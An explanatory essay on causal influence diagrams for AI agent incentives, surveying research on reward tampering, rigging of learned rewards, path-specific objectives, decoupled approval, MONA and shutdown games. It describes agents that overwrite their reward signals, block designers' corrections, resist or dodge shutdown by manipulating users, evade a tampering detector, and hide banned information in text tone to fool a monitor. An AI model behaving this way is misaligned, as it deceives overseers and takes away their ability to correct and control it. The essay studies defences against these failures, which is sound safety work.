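A graph shows which influences could matter, but not how much. If both posts got 0.5 from a calm user, and stirring up the user raised the polarising post to 0.501, the instrumental control incentive would still be present, and the diagram would be the same as when opinion was worth 0.4. Everitt and colleagues leave measuring an agent's degree of influence to future work. Carey adds that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows it.

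The graph also does not show which way an agent would push a variable. The definition of an instrumental control incentive uses "≠" rather than ">", so it includes influence that leaves the agent worse off, as in the trolley problem. Suppose a recommendation system's user would click polarising posts with probability 0.9 when calm and 0.8 when stirred up. The system would still show polarising posts, because the user would click a neutral post with a probability of only 0.5. It would have an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion but no motive to stir the user up, because it would get more clicks if the user stayed calm.

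The incentive can also be absent when some optimal policies exploit the variable. Ward and colleagues describe a video recommender that can keep a user watching with either something the user likes or addictive content. If we add a node for craving, which only addictive content causes, and either liking or craving is enough to keep the user watching, both policies always succeed and so both are optimal. An incentive to influence craving exists only if every optimal policy gains through it, and the policy that shows what the user likes does not. The system therefore has no such incentive, but it may still show the addictive content. Only the absence of a path through craving rules out such gains under every policy.

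Carey and colleagues warn that even a missing path gives little protection if another variable acts as a proxy. Suppose clicks depend on users' anger and not on their opinions, but the posts that make users angriest also make their opinions most extreme. The diagram has no path from opinions to clicks, yet a system that selects posts to make users angry will choose the same posts as one that selects them to make users' opinions extreme.

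## Reading a diagram for reward tampering

Reward reaches an agent through sensors, software and sometimes people, and the agent may be able to interfere with any of these. Everitt and Hutter imagine a program that looks after a company's computers and earns reward for keeping them fast and secure. The program finds a variable in memory that always matches its reward. Changing the variable raises the reward far above its normal range, so the program changes it, then encrypts the system to stop anyone from changing it back.

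The path test for instrumental control incentives can reveal this danger only if the diagram includes the relevant path. Everitt and Hutter therefore propose a procedure for drawing the diagram and checking it.

### Two questions about every node

The modeller first draws a causal graph of the agent and its surroundings, with a function node for every rule that the agent's actions could change. If the agent could alter parts of itself, those parts need nodes too. The modeller then asks whether each node could be wrong or misleading, and whether the agent's actions, or anything else, could modify it in a way the designers did not intend.

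Everitt and Hutter apply this to a preprogrammed reward function, which the designers write before they launch the agent and never correct. The intended part of the graph is:

- Designers' preferences → Designers → Reward function → Reward
- Action → State → Observation → Reward

Many models make the reward depend directly on the state. This one puts an observation in between, because a real reward function has to work from sensor readings. Three unintended arrows complete the graph:

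- Action → Reward function
- Action → Observation
- Action → Reward

The table gives an example for each question. Only the boat race really happened.

| Node | Wrong or misleading | Modified by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | An agent that should win a boat race in a video game goes round in circles, hitting the same targets for points | An agent that receives wireless updates writes its own, which always gives the maximum reward |
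| Observation | A cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no dirt points its camera at a clean part of the room | A surveillance system that earns reward for low crime short-circuits its cameras |
| Reward | The signal repeats any mistake in the reward function | The program that looks after computers overwrites the variable |

The reward function and the observation both lie on a path from action to reward, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on each. It also admits one on the state, which the designers want the agent to influence. The path test cannot distinguish this intended incentive from the other two, so Everitt and Hutter colour the intended arrow green and the others red.

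The test also misses mistakes in the reward function. The boat that circles for points uses only the intended path from action to reward, and the graph would look the same if the designers had scored the race properly. In their 2019 paper on reward tampering (revised in 2021), Everitt and colleagues call this kind of failure "reward gaming". They reserve "reward tampering" for changes to the process that produces the reward, and distinguish tampering with the reward function, with the feedback that trains it, and with its inputs.

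### Writing down unknown ways to tamper

In the full version of the 2018 graph, the unintended arrows are dashed because they stand for ways of tampering that the designers do not know about. To write equations for these arrows anyway, Everitt and Hutter use corruption functions, written C:

- Reward = C_r(the reward function's verdict on the history so far)
- Reward function = C_R(previous reward function)
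- Observation = C_o(what the sensors would normally report)

The current state and action determine each C. Normally, each C is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. When the program overwrites its reward variable, C_r turns every input into a very high number. The state matters because the same command would do nothing on a computer that stored the reward elsewhere.

The equations show why changing the reward function is more serious than changing one reward. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.2 in each of ten steps, and the maximum per step is 1. Overwriting only the reward at step 3 raises the total from 2 to 2.8. Replacing the reward function at step 3 with one that always gives 1 raises the total to 8.4, because each step inherits its reward function from the step before.

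Everitt and Hutter prove that a reward function that penalises tampering gives little protection against a capable reward maximiser. Any history with the maximum reward at every step is optimal for such an agent, whatever tampering produced it, and a penalty has no effect once the agent has replaced the function that imposes it. An honest history with the maximum reward at every step would be equally good, so the theorem does not imply that the agent will tamper. But honest work rarely gets the maximum reward, and when it doesn't, an agent that knows how to tamper does better by tampering. This reasoning applies to agents that maximise the reward signal, which trained models may or may not do.

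### Judging the future by today's reward function

The alternative is to change what the agent maximises. A standard agent predicts the rewards it will receive and adds them up. Everitt and Hutter compare this with an agent that simulates possible futures and scores them with the reward function it has now:

- standard agent: Σ γᵏ × r_k
- current-reward-function agent: Σ γᵏ × R_t(h_k)

Here r_k is the reward signal at step k, γ is the discount factor, h_k is the simulated history up to step k, and R_t is the reward function at the current time t. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Schmidhuber (2007), who was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. The 2018 report calls it "simulation optimisation", and the later paper calls it "current-RF optimisation".

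The grid of rocks and diamonds described earlier shows the difference. The agent could bring one diamond to the goal area and earn 1, or it could flip the stored value of a rock, bring a diamond and two rocks, and earn 3. A standard agent prefers the second plan. An agent that uses its current reward function scores that plan at −1, so it brings only the diamond.

In the graph, future reward signals and future reward functions no longer have arrows into the agent's utility. The current reward function still has one, but the agent's next action comes too late to change it. This removes the paths from the action to the utility through the reward signal and the reward function. The path through the observation remains, because the simulated history consists of actions and observations. The surveillance system would still short-circuit its cameras if its current reward function gave a high score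 to a blank screen.

The design requires an agent that can find out what reward it would get in a situation without entering that situation. A causal influence diagram shows this as an information link from the reward function to the action. The agent also needs a model of its environment to produce the simulations, but many successful agents, including Q-learners, have no explicit model. Everitt and Hutter found no way to separate the simulation from the scoring in such agents, and left this as an open problem.

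### A policy for now or for ever

An agent's reward function may change later, because of an accident, an attack or a correction by the designers. Everitt and Hutter describe two ways for the agent to evaluate a policy π at time t:

- E[U | do(π_t = π)]
- E[U | do(π_t = π, π_{t+1} = π, …)]

In the first expression, the agent adopts the policy now and predicts what it will actually do afterwards, including what it will do if its reward function changes. In the second, it assumes it will follow the policy forever.

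Suppose that a diamond in the goal area earns 1 per step and there are ten steps left. After five steps, the designers will change the value of a diamond to −1, and the agent will then push the diamond out. The agent could block the change, at a cost of 1. The table shows how each kind of agent scores its options, using the current reward function. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Allow the change | Block the change |
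|---|---|---|
| Policy set now | 5 | 9 |
| Policy assumed to last for ever | 10 | 9 |

The agent that predicts its own future behaviour blocks the change. The other agent allows it, because it wrongly expects to keep collecting diamonds for all ten steps.

Everitt and colleagues call these agents "TI-considering" and "TI-ignoring", where TI stands for time inconsistency, the problem of having different goals at different times. A TI-considering agent has this path in its diagram:

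Action 1 → Reward function 2 ⋯> Action 2 → State 3 → Utility

The utility here uses the first reward function. The agent therefore has an incentive to influence the second reward function, and it typically does best by keeping the second the same as the first.

A TI-ignoring agent needs two diagrams, one for reality and one for what the agent assumes. In the second diagram, both actions are chosen to maximize reward under the first reward function. The second reward function is therefore irrelevant to choosing the second action, and the minimal reduction deletes the link between them. No path from the first action to utility then runs through the second reward function, so the agent has no incentive to change or protect it.

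A TI-considering agent protects its reward function from hackers and its own mistakes, but also from its designers. A TI-ignoring agent lets its designers correct the function but does nothing to prevent damage to it, and may take steps that make a correction pointless. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that can start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop. The agent correctly predicts that people want only a million diamonds and will change its reward function when they have them. It starts the process anyway because its current function rewards every diamond.

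Self-protection doesn't help if the agent protects the wrong thing. A TI-considering agent that maximises the reward signal will protect its drive to maximise that signal, but not the reward function, since any function that gives high rewards serves that drive.

The training method may affect which kind of agent results. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally produce TI-ignoring agents, because it estimates an action's value on the assumption that the agent will choose the best actions afterwards. A related method, SARSA, uses the actions the agent actually takes next, and may produce TI-considering agents.

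These results assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If a trading partner could read the function, even a TI-ignoring agent might gain by changing it to make a promise credible. In the diagram, the partner's access would add an arrow from the second reward function to the third state, creating a new path to utility.

### Tampering with human feedback

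An agent that faithfully follows its current reward function will also follow any mistakes in it. The usual remedy is to let people give feedback while the agent is running, and to update the reward function accordingly. But this adds another path:

Action → Feedback → Reward function → Reward

Everitt and Hutter give the example of a city that puts a program in charge of water, traffic and public funding. The program learns what residents want from a web form. While trying to improve the form, it discovers that it can submit any number of preferences itself, and it soon approves all its own actions.

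A TI-ignoring agent that uses its current reward function avoids this incentive because it scores its plans without considering how future feedback will change that function. But it also ignores what it could predict about that feedback. If the agent knows that people object to stealing but its reward function does not yet penalize stealing, it will carry out a plan to steal.

Everitt and colleagues propose two designs that use such knowledge. In "direct learning", the agent's utility depends on a latent variable, the reward function that people intend, and the agent treats feedback only as evidence about this variable. The agent's actions cannot change what people originally intended, so the diagram has no path from an action through the intended reward function to utility.

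This works because an agent that reasons by the rules of probability cannot expect to shift its own beliefs in a chosen direction. Suppose the city's program thinks there is a 60 percent chance that residents want better schools. It may expect a survey to raise or lower this figure, but its average over the possible results must still be 60 percent. If the program submitted a thousand votes itself, they would not change the figure, because it knows where they came from. Everitt and Hutter show that the incentive can return if a separate component learns the reward function and treats every vote as genuine.

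Direct learning still gives the agent a reason to influence feedback, but only to make it more informative. The main difficulty is specifying how feedback relates to what people intend, because a mistake there will lead the agent to the wrong conclusion. The agent may also be unable to distinguish a good situation from one where it has corrupted the score if people give only a score for the current situation. Feedback about other situations, such as demonstrations or comparisons between past events, lets it cross-check.

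In the other design, which is counterfactual, the agent scores its plans with the reward function that people would have taught it if it had followed some fixed, safe policy. This is a nested counterfactual like the one about the drug and aspirin. Manipulating the actual feedback doesn't change the hypothetical feedback, so the agent gains nothing by it. But the agent also can't improve its reward function by asking a useful question, unless it would have asked the same question under the safe policy. It must also be able to work out what would have happened under that policy.

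Both designs depend on a learning process that the designers may have got wrong. Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent TI-ignoring about changes to this process. The agent would then not resist if people replaced the process with one that kept the current reward function.

### Tampering with the inputs

The path through the observation is harder to remove because the reward function needs some source of information. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time. It can visit a special square to add a fake diamond to its view, like taping a small picture to a camera lens. Its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its view of the goal area, so the best strategy is to fill the view with fake diamonds and walk to the goal area. If the agent uses the same camera to find its way, the fake diamonds also make its own task harder, which discourages tampering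 somewhat. Giving the reward function a separate camera removes this disadvantage.

One solution is to base reward on the whole history of actions and observations. In this grid, a function that rewards the agent only for stepping up, stepping right and then stopping makes tampering pointless. Such a function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. But designers who already knew the policy could program it directly, so the result doesn't provide a useful way to find a solution.

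The other solution is to reward the agent based on its beliefs about the world instead of what the camera shows. A model that predicts future observations has to keep track of where the real diamonds are, because the fake ones can disappear. In the grid, adding a fifth fake diamond clears them from view. The reward function can then count the diamonds the agent believes are in the goal area.

This moves the problem to the predictive model, which the agent might also change. A TI-considering agent has an incentive to preserve the model, while a TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence it, again provided the model is private. Even then, the design works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs and observations sometimes reveal whether the task is complete. Otherwise, the agent could look for beliefs that the reward function misinterprets, which would be gaming rather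 than tampering.

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter argue in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* that a clear design principle, with a precise account of the problem it solves, removes the need to guess which agents are safe. The paper gives such accounts for its principles, but leaves turning them into practical algorithms and testing those algorithms to future work. The analysis also assumes discrete time steps and well-defined channels through which the agent acts and observes, and it does not cover harmful side effects.

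### Rigging and influencing

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) takes a different approach to feedback tampering, describing three instructions to an agent about an envelope. If the agent must maximise the reward function that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it cannot affect its goal. If it must maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own goal. If it must maximise what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, writing in the envelope again does not change its goal.

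Their central object is a learning process, ρ, which gives the probability of each reward function R after a complete history h:

P(R | h, ρ)

A process is "uninfluenceable" if it amounts to finding out a fact about the environment. Formally, there must be a rule η that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each possible environment μ, so that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | μ, η) × P(μ | h)

A process is "unriggable" if the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenced.

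For example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on which parent the child asks and what that parent answers. Being a banker earns 10 and being a doctor earns 1.

- If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one only reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is 50 percent whichever parent the child asks. Yet it is open to influence. When the parents disagree, the choice of parent determines the career.
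- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, and the child can simply choose a career.

In all three cases, a causal graph of the conversation has the same path from the question through the answer to the reward function. We can redraw the graph with the reward function depending on the environment alone, but only when the parents are certain to agree. Whether the path is harmless therefore depends on the probabilities.

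An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that will play chess as white or black depending on a coin flip, with a reward for winning. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards, so that it earns the reward when its opponent wins. The chance of a reward for white winning is 50 percent with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

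A riggable process can even lead an agent to accept a certain loss under every reward function in order to be judged by a more generous one. Suppose the child knows the parents' answers, and asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 earned by asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. Conversely, for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions leads the agent to make one.

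They also trained simulated agents with Q-learning on a small grid containing both parents, some money and a stethoscope. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The first answer the standard agent received determined its reward function, which stayed an even mixture of the two possible reward functions if the agent never asked. The counterfactual agent used the answer the mother would have given, which they treated as correct.

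| What the agent knows about the answers | Standard agent's best policy | Reward by its own measure | Reward by the correct measure | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Ask the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
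| They will agree, with either answer equally likely | Ask the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say "banker", the standard agent walks over to ask even though it can already predict the answer. When both parents are certain to say "doctor", it avoids asking so that the mixture still gives it half credit for the money. The counterfactual agent does neither, but it succeeds partly because the experiment used its default policy to define the correct answer.

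Armstrong and colleagues also prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward functions. For the independent parents, the counterpart gives the child 14.5 if both would say "banker", 5.5 if they would disagree and −3.5 if both would say "doctor". After the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to give either answer, so the child expects (14.5 + 5.5) / 2 = 10, as before. Because the expected rewards match, the best behaviour is also the same. The counterpart of the chess agent's process would therefore still lead it to lose on purpose, so an agent may have the wrong goal even if it cannot influence that goal.

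*Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020) translates between this approach and that of Everitt and colleagues. The environment μ in the first corresponds to the environment combined with the reward function that people intend in the second. The graphs are almost the same for uninfluenceable processes, which include direct learning and the counterfactual design. Carey suggests in a comment on the post that uninfluenceability resembles having no effect in any individual case, while unriggability resembles having no effect on average. The chess agent shows the difference, since its swap changes the reward function on every flip but leaves the average unchanged.

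The two approaches differ more over corrections. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". But their formula scores a policy by the reward function that the agent ends up with. A TI-ignoring agent scores it by its current reward function, so it has no reason to rig a process that people can still change. However, it also can't act in advance on corrections it foresees.

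## Redesigning an agent to remove an unwanted incentive

Some designs against reward tampering cut the path from the agent's action through its future reward function to its utility. The same approach works for other sensitive variables, such as a user's opinions.

Designers can remove the incentive by cutting the causal path either before or after the variable. They can cut it before the variable by preventing the agent's decision from affecting the variable, for example by keeping a reward function on a computer that the agent can't reach. This is hard to do for opinions, since any post may influence the person who reads it. They can cut the path after the variable by changing the objective so that it no longer depends on the variable. *Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding the recommender according to a frozen model of the user's original preferences. The user's opinions may still change,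 but the change doesn't affect the recommender's reward.

### Delicate state

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a general version of this repair. It divides the state of the world into a robust part, S, and a "delicate" part, Z. A delicate variable is both subtle (hard to write a reward for) and manipulable (deliberate influence on it can easily do harm). A person's political beliefs are an example. It may be unethical to rank them, so designers can't just reward the system for producing the right ones. Other variables are subtle because the law forbids deliberate influence, as with some market prices, or because the agent could disable whatever enforces the reward.

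Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the variable is also stable, meaning that the agent is unlikely to do harm by influencing it unintentionally. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare a stable variable to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right spots but withstands being used as a mallet. One bad outcome can show that a variable is unstable, but they know of no general way to prove that a variable is stable.

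### Path-specific objectives

A path-specific objective scores an action a as if the delicate variables had developed the way they would have after some default action ā:

E[U_{π, a, Z_ā}]

Here π is the policy that the agent expects to follow afterwards, and Z_ā stands for the values that the delicate variables would have taken after ā. The action keeps its other effects. In the graph, using Z_ā removes the arrows into later delicate variables from both the actions and the robust state, through which an action could otherwise affect Z indirectly. No directed path from the action to Z remains, so the altered diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on Z. The path still exists in the real world, but the agent is optimal for the altered diagram, so that diagram shows its incentives.

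Suppose the neutral post is the default in the recommender's table of click rates. The objective then scores each post as if the user's opinion stayed calm, which gives the neutral post 0.5 and the polarising post 0.4. The system therefore shows the neutral post and gets 0.3 fewer clicks than it could have, because the polarising post would actually have received 0.8.

The choice of default matters. If the default were the polarising post, the objective would hold the user's opinion fixed at "stirred", and the polarising post would score higher, at 0.8 to 0.6. The system would still have no incentive to influence opinion, but it would stir up the user.

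Suppose that a calm user would click the polarising post with probability 0.55 instead of 0.4. With the neutral default restored, the polarising post has the higher click probability, 0.55 against 0.5, so the system shows it and the user ends up stirred. The shift in opinion is now a side effect, which the path-specific objective doesn't prevent. Whether the repair works depends on stability, which the diagram doesn't show.

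Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the objective in two small simulations. In one, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate scores the short way as if the person were still there, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long way.

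They then made the agent act at random 10 percent of the time, so that it sometimes barged by accident. When the person was already in the river, the agent took the short way. Its average reward was 1.43. Under a corrected reward that subtracted 11 for barging, it averaged 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent. The agent therefore adapts to changes in the delicate variable, including those it caused by accident.

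The other simulation modelled a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever types of article they saw. Over 100 runs, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' interests without much loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 percent to the training time. But interests drifted even when the system chose articles at random, because the simulation made them unstable by design. Removing the incentive therefore only reduced the drift.

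### Impact measures

An impact measure is a penalty for changing a variable, whatever the reason for the change. Suppose the designers of the altered recommender subtract 0.5 from the score whenever the user ends up stirred. The polarising post then scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the recommender chooses the neutral post, which scores 0.5. The penalty prevents the side effect that the path-specific objective allowed.

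However, it also adds a path from the post through opinion to the penalty, which gives the system a reason to control opinion. Suppose a news story is about to stir the user, and only a soothing post, with a click rate of 0.35, would prevent this. The neutral post would score 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and the polarising post 0.3, so the system would choose the soothing post to stop the user from reacting to the news. A path-specific objective never rewards this, because it fixes opinion at the same value for every post.

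The designers could instead measure change from the opinion the user would have had after a neutral post. The user would then be free to react to the news. But whenever the system's own posts had moved the user's opinion away from that baseline, the system would still gain by steering it back.

### Estimating clicks that never happened

To use the path-specific objective, the recommender's designers need to know the rate at which users would click a polarising post if it left them calm, which is 0.4. They can't estimate this rate from their records, because in this model polarising posts always stir the user. Measuring it by experiment would also be hard, because the experimenter would have to show users a polarising post and keep it from changing their opinion.

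The problem is worse over several steps. A post may keep a user on the site for longer, and the extra time may affect both later clicks and later opinions. Scoring the post then requires both the time the user spends after seeing it, to measure its effect on clicks, and the time they would have spent after the default post, to measure its effect on opinions. No experiment can show both for the same user. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt cite a theorem that such effects cannot be identified from experiments. (A stray "no" in their printed statement of the theorem reverses its condition.) In a simulator, designers can compute the effects by running both versions. Otherwise, they can approximate Z_ā with a trusted policy, with a rule for how the variable usually changes, or with its present value. Each of these removes the incentive, even if the estimate is poor.

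In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues describe how to build such a simulator from a recommender's records. They train a network to infer a user's next preferences from the lists of items the user has seen and the user's choices. They assume a rule for turning preferences into choices, in which users are more likely to choose items they like more. Because the simulator separates preferences from choices, one can estimate how much a user would have valued the same items if the user's preferences had been different.

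They propose two sets of "safe" preferences for this comparison: those the user started with, and those the user would have developed with a random recommender, as a stand-in for natural change. Their training objective is ordinary engagement plus the value of the items under both sets of preferences. The table shows average total engagement over 1,000 simulated histories.

| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences |
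|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-term system got the most engagement by changing users' preferences so that they liked items they would otherwise have disliked. The penalty removed most of this effect but reduced engagement by about 30 percent.

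These systems trained directly on the simulated users. When Carroll and colleagues trained a penalised system on their learned model instead, it did nearly as well, with a combined score of 15.52 against 16.05. In their figures, the learned model ranks both penalised systems far above the unpenalised ones but reverses the order of the two penalised systems, although they report that it ranks systems in the right order.

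The users were simulated, and the model was given the rule for their choices in advance, so the results don't show that the method would recover real people's preferences. The objective also still rewards actual engagement, including engagement gained by changing users' preferences. It is closer to an impact measure than to a path-specific objective. Carroll and colleagues warn that penalising every departure from initial preferences would produce a system that actively keeps people's preferences static.

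### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to train an agent on a supervisor's approval of its actions so that the agent doesn't benefit from influencing that feedback. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the answer.

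Suppose the supervisor scores work 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next score the agent receives. An agent that asks about the action it takes receives 1 for work and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Suppose instead that the agent takes each action half the time and independently draws the action it asks about. Tampering then adds 5 on average to the score for either action. Work averages 6 and tampering 5, so the agent learns to work.

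The proof for one version of the algorithm has the same form. If k is the action in the question and c is the amount added by tampering, the corruption contributes this to the expected update:

E[c × ∇log π(k | s)] = E[c] × E[∇log π(k | s)] = 0

The two factors separate because the agent draws k independently of its action, and the second factor is always zero. The argument holds only if tampering adds the same amount to the answer to every question. If tampering added 10 only to answers about tampering, it would average 5 while work would average 1, and the agent would learn to tamper. Uesato and colleagues think their assumption is too strong for many real settings.

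The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the agent's feedback, and the agent can move the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
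| True reward that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval rows use the policy-gradient version of the algorithm. A Q-learning version tampered in 26 percent of episodes without decoupling and 12 percent with it. Most of the improvement over ordinary reward therefore came from approval itself. The approval agents maximise approval for the current step only, so they tampered when they came across the blocks but had no reason to look for them. The detector did not help because the agent learned to avoid detection by moving the blocks a little at a time.

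Approval demands a lot of the supervisor, who must judge actions that the agent never takes and foresee their consequences. In the experiment, a network that had already learned the task from secure rewards took the place of a human supervisor.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt classify decoupled approval as a special case of a path-specific objective, with feedback as the delicate variable. Uesato and colleagues mention influence diagrams only as related work and instead analyse the learning algorithm itself, because its utility function may not be obvious. For example, their Q-learning agent tampered more often when they left out a correction for how frequently it asked about each action, even though the feedback function was the same.

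### Short-sighted agents with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use causal influence diagrams more directly. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learner, a MONA agent ignores later rewards and maximises only

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Paths from the action through future states to future rewards no longer end in the agent's utility. The paper proves from the diagrams that an ordinary agent has control incentives on present and future states and rewards, while a MONA agent has them only on those of the current step. This cut is broader than a path-specific objective's, because it removes every incentive to prepare for later rewards. Designers therefore don't need to list the delicate variables.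 But the agent still gains by misleading the overseer about its current action.

In the first of three experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, wrote tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct tests that were so simple that poor code could pass them. With MONA, the same rewards led to a lower measured score but better results on separate, high-quality tests.

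In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. Its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the form, while the MONA agent's score barely changed. The monitor may not be the reason the ordinary agent hid the information, because the agent still hid it in one run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality. The model probably already tended to avoid the subject.

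The third experiment used a grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original project's data that a neural network with ordinary training blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes in 91.5 percent of cases. With MONA and ideal approval, it never did this, and it completed the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time.

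For the method to work, approval has to reflect whether the overseer can see why a step is useful, not how well the step turns out. In the loan task, the MONA researchers tried basing approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the decision maker finished the job. The agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summary, and nationality affected the decisions again. An overseer who consulted a prediction market could have the same problem, because traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward.

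Heath replaced the ideal approval with learned approval, using one classifier for intended behaviour and one for blocking the camera. The best version never blocked the camera but completed the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the low rate may mostly reflect too little training. The lack of camera blocking is also weak evidence of safety, because the agent had learned to do very little. This overseer also needs a classifier to detect camera blocking, which MONA is meant to prevent without anyone having to detect it.

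Even when MONA works, its agents won't learn excellent strategies that no overseer can recognise, such as the 37th move of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, in its second game against Lee Sedol. MONA also can't prevent cheating within one step, such as writing code that contains the expected answers to the tests. Steps must therefore be small enough for the overseer to judge, which may be a severe limit for very capable systems. In January 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended closer monitoring instead.

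### The shutdown game

Designers may also want to remove an agent's incentive to influence the person who can switch it off. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, model this as a game with two decisions by the agent:

D₁ ⇢ H ⇢ D₂ ⇢ S ⇢ U

In one example, a chatbot first chooses how to talk to a user (D₁). The user then either asks it to shut down (H = 0) or lets it continue, and the chatbot decides whether to comply (D₂). The variable S is 0 if the chatbot and any other agents it has created have really shut down. U is the user's utility, with 0 as the neutral level.

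They define three conditions:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The agent shuts down whenever the user asks, even if such a request would never normally come.
- Vigilance: the user asks for shutdown whenever, given what the user knows, continuing has a lower expected utility than stopping.
- Caution: E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Shutting the agent down would not, on average, leave the user below the neutral level.

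Vigilance, obedience and caution together guarantee that the user's expected utility is at least 0. When continuing looks worse than stopping, a vigilant user asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The average result is therefore no worse than always stopping, and caution means always stopping is worth at least 0.

Suppose that half of users gain 1 from talking to the chatbot and half lose 3, while shutdown is worth 0. If all three conditions hold and only the second group asks for shutdown, the average per user is 0.5. If the chatbot ignores requests, the average is −1. It is also −1 if the chatbot obeys but misleads users so that nobody asks. If the chatbot has made itself so indispensable that shutdown is worth −5, even vigilant users who lose 3 will not ask for it, and the average is again −1.

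Obedience and vigilance also keep the user in control if the user's preferences change. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy has both properties if and only if it would do at least as well as shutdown under any change in the user's preferences and requests that leaves vigilance intact. A chatbot that manipulates its user, works out what the user really wants and disobeys accordingly may shut down whenever it should, but it would do worse than shutdown if the user came to care only about being obeyed.

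The table shows what four proposals achieve.

| Proposal | Obedience | Vigilance | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Only for requests that may really come, and only if earlier actions left shutdown possible | Not ensured | Not ensured |
| Causal indifference | Yes, if some policy is obedient and the penalty for disobeying is large enough | Not ensured | Not ensured |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Not ensured | Not ensured | Not ensured |
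| Constrained optimisation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Utility indifference compensates the agent when it receives a shutdown request, so that it gains nothing by preventing or causing one. But the agent plans at D₁ as if no request will come, so it may create other agents that don't shut down. Causal indifference uses the sum of the agent's score with the request set to "continue" and its score with the request set to "shut down". This path-specific objective cuts the path from D₁ to H and makes the agent prepare for both possibilities.

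Neither kind of indifference ensures vigilance. Carey and Everitt give an example in which manipulating the user raises the agent's reward even when the shutdown request is held fixed. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the user and then obey. Some users who should ask for shutdown no longer do, and the average utility is −1/4. As with the altered recommender, the harm remains as a side effect after the incentive is removed.

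In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent tries to maximise the user's utility, which it learns from the user's behaviour. This can go wrong if the agent starts with a mistaken model of the user. In one example, the agent expects its own manipulation to distort what the user says. But the user reports accurately, so the agent corrects for a distortion that didn't happen and takes the wrong action.

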